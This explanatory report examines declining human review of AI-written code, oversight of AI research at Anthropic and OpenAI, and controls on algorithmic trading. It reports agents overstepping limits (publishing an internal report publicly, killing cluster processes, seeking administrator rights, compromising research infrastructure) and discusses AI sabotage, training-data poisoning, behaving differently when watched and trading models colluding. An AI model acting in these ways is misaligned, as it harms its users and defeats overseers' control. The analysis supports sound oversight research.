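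Reviewers were not more lenient with code because AI had written it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments. They were no less likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. Reviewers still engaged with the changes they examined, but there were far more than they could examine.

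Careful review at the company did not get faster. Before the increase, one in ten substantively reviewed pull requests took more than about 63 hours from first work to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because more pull requests skipped substantive review. Late in the period, the company also began allowing some to merge on the basis of AI review and automatic approval.

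The fall in substantive review only roughly measures how much human attention the company lost. A reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment, or leave a comment that is only a word of thanks. Some reviewers may also have stayed silent because an AI reviewer had already raised their point. But nearly a third of the company's pull requests had no human review, not even a silent approval.

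The study explains the rise in output better than the decline in review. He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer began using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that changed everyone's output, such as a holiday or a new company target. They estimate, in their main analysis, that AI used as much as it was by April 2026 raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its previous level.

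They could not do the same for review because automated reviewers were introduced across the whole company at about the time of the June 2025 announcement, which left no comparable group without them. The review figures come from a single company, and other factors may have contributed to them. The company also adopted AI unusually eagerly and set no limits on AI spending, so most firms are likely to change more slowly.

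### What reverts miss

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers after they took up AI. One might expect more reverts if thinner review were letting bad code through.

However, the number of reverts (pull requests that undo earlier changes) can rise even as their share of all pull requests falls. He et al. estimate that by April 2026 AI use had raised each developer's reverts to 1.4 times their earlier level and all pull requests to 1.8 times. With that growth, a team that used to submit 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, would submit 180, about 2.8 of them reverts. Its revert rate would fall from 2% to under 1.6%.

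A revert also depends on someone noticing a fault, tracing it to a particular change and deciding to undo that change instead of writing a correction. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and neither does convoluted code that works now but makes later changes harder. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. A fault repaired with new code is recorded as a bug fix, not a revert. At the company, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, a larger increase than for pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes corrected old faults or new ones.

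They did check whether developers tended to submit a bug fix in the one or two weeks after an AI-authored change. Developers were no more likely to submit a fix in the same repository (where a project's code is stored) than to submit a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was coarse because it could not match a fix to the file that needed it.

The evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality. We would also expect it if AI reviewers caught most of what people used to catch, or if human comments had seldom prevented the kind of fault that leads to a revert. There is some reason to doubt the first explanation, since *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers' comments on abandoned public pull requests were mostly noise. Revert rates also don't measure how well review serves another purpose, making sure that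 more than one person understands the code.

### Why studies of public code seem to disagree

Anyone can read the review history of public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together, but two studies from 2026 appear to give opposite answers about whether people review what agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for human-written code.

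Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Duma and colleagues used a public dataset called AIDev. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset, with reviews up to July 2025. If Duma and colleagues' data cover a similar period, their 61.4% should be compared with Agarwal and colleagues' starting figure of over 50%, before the fall to 12%. Those two figures roughly agree.

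The unreviewed share also depends on which projects are counted. Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of agent-written pull requests went unreviewed across all the popular AIDev repositories that had them. The share fell to 28.9% when they kept only repositories for which they also had human-written pull requests, which implies about 74% in the repositories they left out. Some of those may be projects in which one person works with an agent and has no colleague to ask for a review. The 28.9% is the fairer figure to compare with Agarwal and colleagues' results, which cover only projects with both kinds of pull request.

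The studies also define review differently. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed if a person or an AI system had commented on it, and as unreviewed if someone had approved it without commenting. Agarwal and colleagues counted review by any person, including the person who had set the agent to work, and looked only at merged pull requests.

The same records can give very different unreviewed shares depending on how they are averaged. Suppose one large project merges 1,000 agent-written pull requests, 600 of them without review, while nine small projects merge ten each and review them all. Pooling all the pull requests gives an unreviewed share of 55% (600 out of 1,090). Averaging the ten projects' rates gives 6%, and the median project's rate is zero. If the large project then began reviewing nearly everything, the pooled share would fall sharply even though nothing had changed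 in the other nine.

The fall from over 50% to about 12% is a pooled figure of this kind. In the median project, the unreviewed share was close to zero in every month, for both agent-written and human-written code, so a few busy projects could account for much of the fall. The share of projects that merged all their agent-written pull requests without review also dropped, from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Some of that drop might come from more careful projects starting to use agents, rather than from careless projects starting to review more.

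| What the study counted | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review, all popular repositories (Duma and colleagues) | 61.4% | not compared |
| No recorded review, repositories with both kinds (Duma and colleagues) | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| No human comment, repositories with both kinds (Duma and colleagues) | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Merged without human review, pooled, February 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | about 12% | about 14% |
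| Merged without human review, average project, whole period (Agarwal and colleagues) | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Merged with nobody but the author taking part, average project, whole period (Agarwal and colleagues) | 74.6% | 52.0% |

The studies appear to contradict each other mostly because they use different dates, samples and averages. Where they compare code from agents and humans in the same projects, people seem to review both about equally often. Much human-written code in open-source projects also had no recorded review, so an unreviewed pull request from an agent is not by itself a sign that AI has weakened oversight.

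Rules may have helped to bring agents' work into normal review. Hora and Robbes studied the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found that only 118 had a policy on AI contributions, but 74% of those policies required human involvement (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). Projects may also be choosing where to focus their reviews. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merged some code unreviewed, agent-written tests went without review more often (69%) than agent-written bug fixes (25%).

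### Who counts as a reviewer?

The last row of the table depends on whether the agent counts as the code's author or as a tool, which data cannot settle. In the average project, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person involved in 40.1% of merged agent-written pull requests. If the agent is the author, that developer is an independent reviewer, and agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code. If the agent is a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and somebody else took part in about a quarter of cases, compared with nearly half for human-written code.

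It seems right to count the developer as an overseer, since someone who reads an agent's code and understands it can correct it. Merging code without review is then a greater concern when an agent wrote it, because perhaps nobody has read it, whereas a human writer has usually thought their own code through. A 14% unreviewed rate for human-written code is therefore less worrying than a 12% rate for agents' code.

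People also write different comments when they review agents' code. In the repositories with both agent-written and human-written code, Duma and colleagues classified about 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests as instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to repair a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Such an instruction suggests that the person has looked at something, though perhaps only the failed test.

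Reviews could also be getting more superficial, even if more pull requests receive one. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories did not rise over the same months, so these reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

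Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern, meaning that people look less closely after many uneventful reviews. But they did not measure the code's quality, which may have improved because the agents were updated during the period. If it did, approving more code with fewer comments would be reasonable. They also infer that reviewers spent less time inspecting code, but their data show only that the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The finding is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' results, because one study measures how many pull requests get a review and the other measures what happens in a review. Neither study planted known errors, as Anthropic did, so neither shows how many faults reviewers missed.

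### What engineers can and cannot undo

Software engineering has an advantage over most sectors because its main product is easy to restore. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so if a change breaks an online shop's checkout page, an engineer can often bring back yesterday's version within minutes. This makes light review of ordinary changes easier to defend. But restoring the code does not undo harm the faulty version has already done, such as charging 300 customers twice or showing their addresses to strangers.

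An agent's actions can do such damage before anyone merges its code. Anthropic graded the severity of harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a scale based largely on reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scored zero, deleting rows from a live database scored seven, and leaking a company's entire source code scored ten. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action scoring seven or more that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% where the automated check replaced manual approval. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the mode may not explain the difference. Flagged sessions are also not typical, so neither figure measures how common such harm is overall.

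Three actions that the automated check stopped inside Anthropic show why it matters to check before an agent acts. In one, an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Deleting the report afterwards would not have removed any copies people had already made. Another agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and remove hundreds of processors that were training AI models. The engineers would have lost any work they had not saved. A third agent, which needed only to read billing records, tried to grant full administrative control of an account. An administrator could have withdrawn that permission in seconds, but could not have undone whatever someone had done with it in the meantime.

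Engineers therefore have more reason to check actions that expose or destroy data than code they can roll back, but many do the reverse. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% of less careful reviewers who did so. An agent can leak a password if it is allowed to read it and to connect to an outside service. Of all respondents, 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often let them connect to the internet or other outside services without close review.

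## Do AI companies still understand the research their models carry out?

AI companies review code much as other software firms do, but they use new models before anyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that its engineers get early access to its tools. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $160 in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, and Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If better agents lead people to stop checking their work, people at these companies will probably stop first.

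Their errors can also outlast the code that caused them. Suppose an agent writes a program to remove low-quality text from a model's training data, and the program wrongly removes most documents about drug doses. An engineer could correct the program in minutes, but a model already trained on the filtered data would still know too little about doses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that repairing such a flaw means retraining the model, which is expensive, and that the company may never detect it. If the company then used the flawed model to prepare data for the next one, the error could spread to that model too. An agent might also do such damage deliberately. The blog post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could poison future training or sabotage alignment experiments, which test whether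 models behave as their developers intend.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Both figures are for August 2026 and come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as cited by Bodkin and colleagues.

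Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. A researcher can ask an agent to speed up a training program, see that it runs faster, tell the agent to repair a failing test and approve the result without knowing why the program is faster. Another researcher might understand every step. The 26% measures how Anthropic divides the work, and it could be the same whether everyone there understood the results or nobody did.

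The amount of code is a better reason for concern. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to read those lines to understand them. If engineers who used to spend an hour a day reading one another's code now spent four, each line would still get half as much time as before. They also used to know much of the code because they had written it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude.

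OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. A researcher who did nothing but watch agents would therefore have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. An agent may spend some of that hour waiting for an experiment to finish, but in the rest it can write much more than a person can read.

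Researchers also increasingly supervise several agents at once, some of which direct others. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once, counting agents that other agents have started. Anthropic's classification of Claude Code use includes a category for orchestrating agents or automated pipelines. Bodkin and colleagues recount that in July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, placed Anthropic on the third step of a scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward" the fourth. On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". A person whose agent directs twenty others will probably read that agent's summary and not the work of the twenty. This can be reasonable supervision by limits, but the person's understanding then depends on the summary.

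### Why fewer interventions are hard to interpret

If people step in less often, the agents may have improved or the people may have stopped paying attention. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that Claude needed less help.

Anthropic's measure of Claude's success depends on how often researchers correct it. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent needed no corrections. If both the researcher and the judging model overlook a mistake, the session counts as a success. The success rate could therefore rise because researchers became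 less attentive, even if Claude did not improve. It would be surprising if this explained most of the 50-point rise, but the figure alone doesn't rule it out.

At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so people there are still following a good deal of the work. But a researcher may have intervened because the method was subtly wrong, or just to paste in an error message and ask the agent to try again. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest published proxy for understanding, but criticise it for not separating these cases. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier labelled uncertain, which probably include some of the research that is hardest to understand.

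OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning remains a tiny fraction of what its agents write. The people making those decisions have real authority, but they can judge which results to pursue more easily if they know how the agents got them.

People may also give up some of this judgment if models become better at it. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and had Claude models propose the next step. A Claude model, again acting as judge, rated the best model's proposal above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the result does not mean that Claude generally has better judgment.

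### Researchers who no longer read the code

Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Selsam (2026), writing in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* after almost five years at OpenAI, says researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote Selsam's admission of barely looking at raw code anymore. They also quote another OpenAI researcher, the pseudonymous roon, who said staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first has produced. Roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

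At Anthropic, one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

These accounts don't show how common the experience is, because Selsam was writing to warn people about AI and Anthropic chose which employees to quote. Researchers also don't have to read code to understand an experiment, since heads of laboratories have long relied on programs their junior colleagues wrote. More worryingly, Selsam observes that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". The head of a laboratory who doubts a colleague's result can ask someone else to look at it. But if one copy of a model runs the experiment and another checks it, both may make the same mistake, and the researcher will see only that they agree.

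Researchers may also be learning less from one another. OpenAI says that posts in one of its main internal help channels have declined as agents have taken over troubleshooting, and that one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. An Anthropic employee called each favour now asked of Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Using agents saves everyone time, but a colleague who helps repair an experiment also learns how it works.

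### What public AI projects show

Outsiders cannot read these companies' private code, but the review history of public AI projects is open to them. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They separated out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and divided the remaining pull requests by whether they showed traces of AI use.

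| Pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, traces of AI | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Accounts submitting in bulk | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period, whereas human review became less common at the company He and colleagues studied. The large drop in review was among the bulk accounts. People also wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines on ordinary pull requests as they had in early 2024.

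Some of these differences depend on how one counts. The gap between pull requests with and without traces of AI comes largely from repositories that merge many pull requests. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by their number of core contributors instead, both groups had a review rate of about 78% in June 2026. The drop in review among bulk accounts is also smaller in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied. There, people reviewed about 44% of the bulk accounts' pull requests in June 2026, compared with 49% in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone, so some may belong to people running ordinary automation without AI.

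The fall in comments is partly a result of longer pull requests. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without traces of AI grew from about 370 changed lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter rather than half, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Pull requests with traces of AI received about 1.11 comments each but were even longer. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read. Still, a reviewer who writes fewer comments on a change that is 60% longer has probably examined each line less closely.

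The comparison between AI-written and other code is also imprecise, because many AI tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of AI in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026 and treat this as a minimum, so the pull requests without such signs must also include some AI-written code. They also acknowledge that public projects differ from the private research of leading companies. Their results suggest that human attention is declining across AI development, but that most ordinary changes still get some human review.

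### Can testing replace understanding?

AI companies can test much of their research without following every step. If an agent proposes a cheaper way of training a model, researchers can train one and measure the result. Selsam describes AI research as largely a well-defined game of improving a few proxy metrics. Human understanding was never a complete safeguard. Anthropic's engineers wrote and missed the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, and the company estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

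But a good score may not hold outside the test. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A researcher who understood why the method worked on small models would have been more likely to predict this.

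Tests of the models themselves are becoming less reliable too. Selsam argues that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they would behave unobserved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has also found it harder to measure the abilities that matter for AI research.

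### Does openness make these companies look worse?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes a record of how well Anthropic's models predict text before their later training, and notes that AI companies rarely share such data. Anthropic says it also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Few other employers publish how often their staff correct an AI system. An insurer that never counts how often its reviewers overrule its software has no declining figure to explain, so AI companies may look worse than sectors where people check even less.

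However, both companies choose what to disclose. They sell coding agents, so reporting that AI writes a high share of their code also advertises their products. Neither publishes a measure of whether its staff understand that code, which is why Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers must explain their work. OpenAI reports that it shut down a training service on 20 July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but it does not report how long people took to notice.

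Outside evaluators cannot yet fill these gaps. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. They can learn even less about a company that admits no evaluators, and the lack of an outside assessment is not evidence that its staff understand what its AI does.

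## Who oversees trades made faster than people can follow?

Trading firms stopped having people approve individual orders long before anyone built an AI agent. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), states that trading "now occurs in microseconds". A person takes roughly a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, to react to a change on a screen. If an order had to wait for approval, the price on offer would often be gone by the time anyone had read the order.

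People still decide what to trade and within what limits, and software turns those decisions into orders. They supervise the software mainly by preparing it beforehand, building in automatic stops, and reviewing its records afterwards.

| Control | What it does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shows whether new code behaves as intended | Think of the right tests and check the installation |
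| Order and loss limits | Block orders that look mistaken or would exceed a set amount of capital | Choose the limits and connect them to the system that sends orders |
| Kill switch | Cuts a program or a firm off from the market | Decide when to use it, unless it is automatic |
| Exchange circuit breaker | Pauses trading after a sharp price move | Agree in advance on what triggers it |
| Review afterwards | Establishes what happened | Keep records that investigators can use |

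In the United States, the market access rule has made several of these compulsory since 2011. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to block mistaken orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls regularly and its chief executive must certify them every year, but the rule doesn't require anyone to look at individual orders.

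### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began with a decision a person made at ordinary speed. A large mutual fund company wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company could have sold them as a single block or had someone manage the sale, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, but it used an algorithm. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When other firms traded more, it sold more, even if they were trading more because prices were falling. The sale took about 20 minutes. A sale of this size usually took five hours, according to a New York Times article that Posner summarises in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*.

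*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official timeline. The algorithm started at 2:32 p.m., and by 2:45:28 the futures had fallen 5.1%. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures trade, then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Procter & Gamble was down 36% at its lowest, and some shares traded for a penny or less. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

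Traders could see prices plunging but could not tell why. Berman (2010) explains in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the gap between the best buying and selling prices for the futures stayed very narrow, which usually suggests a healthy market. But the buy orders waiting at all prices had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., and then to about 1,000.

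Berman advised the SEC, whose staff interviewed many of the firms that had been trading shares that afternoon. The firms did not know at the time whether prices were really moving that fast or their data were faulty, so many traded less or stopped. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers when the market needed them. The firms' own automatic pauses also started at different times, and Berman compared the result to a stadium with half the crowd standing and half sitting.

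Nobody could explain the crash while it was happening. Regulators published their first report 12 days later, with facts but no real explanation. The SEC took until mid-August to assemble order records from the exchanges, and the joint final report came out on 30 September. In 2015 US authorities added another possible cause when they accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders he never meant to fill.

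The automatic pause seems to have stopped the fall in futures. In testimony that May, CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that the futures stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME Group had an interest in crediting its own software, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But prices had been falling for 13 minutes and steadied as soon as trading resumed, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

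Speed doesn't fully explain why nobody at the fund company intervened. Its algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, then sold the other 40,000 afterward. Someone watching had time to halt the sale, and a minimum price would have halted it automatically.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was installing new code for handling small investors' orders, and a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the installation. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched this function on. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. But Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the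 function, so it no longer stopped when an order was complete.

According to the SEC's order, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the old function, starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Checking them at one second each would have taken a person over 1,100 hours.

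Knight's senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

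The staff therefore knew early that something was wrong, but not why. They searched for the fault while the system kept trading, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then developed the same fault. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had taken on positions that would cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. The losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

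Knight's staff had the authority to stop the system and could have done so without understanding the fault. An automatic limit would have removed the need for them to make that decision. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

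### Which trades can people undo?

Exchanges can cancel trades, but only when the price is plainly absurd. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 whose prices differed by at least 60% from the last price at or before 2:40. The SEC told Congress five days later that this affected 286 securities. The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

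All less extreme trades stood. If a share was trading at $40 at 2:40, an investor whose automatic order sold it for $15 got it back, while one who sold at $17 kept the loss. Investors who sold nearly 500,000 Procter & Gamble shares in the minute when the price was lowest had no remedy, although the price rose by more than a quarter within five minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about $56 billion of shares traded in those 20 minutes, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. Even a loss of a few per cent can be substantial on a large holding.

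Cancelling a trade can also hurt someone else. Suppose a trader bought 100 of those $40 shares at $10 and sold them two minutes later at $30. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, so the trader would have sold 100 shares without owning any. Buying them back at $40 would turn an apparent profit of $2,000 into a loss of $1,000.

The other party to a trade may object to reversing it, whereas an engineer can restore yesterday's code without asking anyone outside the company. Knight's erroneous orders gave some investors better prices than they would otherwise have got and others worse ones, and other parties presumably gained much of the $460 million Knight lost.

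### Did people lose oversight or change its form?

One view is that trading lost human oversight years ago, since nobody judges a trade before it happens and professionals could not explain the flash crash while it was under way. Berman came close to this view when asking whether markets had become so fast and complex that only the most sophisticated firms could monitor their own dealings, and concluded that for many firms the answer might be yes. The opposing view is that people now supervise trading by setting limits instead of judging each trade, and that this mostly works. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended short automatic pauses, which fits this view.

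In the futures market, the flash crash supports the second view. People at the exchange had decided in advance what should trigger a pause, and the software acted on that decision when nobody could have made it in time. People also improved the limits afterwards. By October 2010 the SEC had approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in any of the larger US shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Trading had already paused in about a dozen shares, and the industry generally supported replacing the pauses with price bands outside which no trade could take place. Baum and Laux count limits as oversight only if people can revise them, and here people did, although it took months.

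Knight is a harder case for the second view, because the firm had most of the outward signs of supervision by limits, but its limits were nominal. It had a position limit, a monitoring screen, written procedures and regular reviews. Five months earlier, its chief executive had signed a certificate, believing that Knight's controls complied with the market access rule. But the reviews never covered what would happen if the software that sent orders malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk mistakenly used test data when the market opened, and afterward it changed only the system involved.

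Still, Knight's limits failed because nobody had connected them to its orders, so the case gives little reason to think that properly connected limits would fail. The case does show that the rule alone was not enough, since the rule had been in force for a year and the SEC found the defects only after the loss. Two disasters can't show how often limits work. Regulators investigate failures, but a faulty program that a limit stops after two seconds is unlikely to appear in any public report.

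On this evidence, people no longer oversee single trades but still have some oversight of the system that makes them. That oversight works best against kinds of failure they have already imagined or experienced. For example, a fault like Knight's could easily fail to trigger the 10% rule, because a share can move 10% over 45 minutes without moving that much in any five-minute period.

### When AI chooses the strategy

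The algorithms behind both events were carrying out decisions that people had made. Knight's customers had placed 212 orders, so software could have compared the orders leaving the firm with those that had come in. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking such a check. If an AI system chooses its own strategy, there is no original order specifying how much it should trade, so its trades can't be checked this way. Limits on its total position and losses would still contain the damage, but they would not show whether it was doing what its owners wanted.

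The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes two ways AI trading could go wrong. A trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. Several models might also collude without their managers intending or noticing it. Either could happen while every model stayed within its firm's limits. In a simpler case, many models built on similar data could all sell at once without any of them exceeding those limits. No single firm's limits would prevent the sell-off, though a market-wide circuit breaker might slow it.

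In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify market swings if they respond to the same triggers in similar ways (Breeden, 2026). She proposed studying whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that people can realistically approve everything agents do. People could not approve single orders in 2010 either, but Breeden was also talking about agents that devise strategies and make payments, decisions people have so far mostly made themselves.

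The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion at a forum that the Bank runs with industry and academics. Members doubted whether existing kill switches and circuit breakers could keep up with the speed of AI agents' decisions. An automatic stop can act as fast as an agent, so this worry applies mainly to stops that wait for a person. Some members also said that switching off a system might block payments that other people depend on. That risk could make staff hesitate to stop it.

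Some members suggested checking whether AI poses new risks compared with older algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI operates on a different scale and, unlike a traditional algorithm, may not respond the same way each time. The second difference matters for testing because an AI model that passes a test might behave differently when it meets the same conditions again.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, says that trading firms struggle to predict and limit what AI will do, especially as market conditions change. The Bank also asks whether regulators have the information and the means to contain what many models do together. It is studying AI trading and working on Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. In January, members of the British parliament had criticised regulators for a "wait-and-see approach", according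 to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. A simulation lets regulators look for herding before it happens with real money, though simulated agents may not behave like the ones firms eventually use.

### How much freedom do firms give AI?

So far, financial firms seem to use AI widely without letting it trade on its own. The July report found that trading firms used their more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. In October, a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, found limited use of AI in autonomous trading and execution (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*).

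Trade reports from November also suggest that AI has limited autonomy in capital markets. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in one survey had generative AI in production. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

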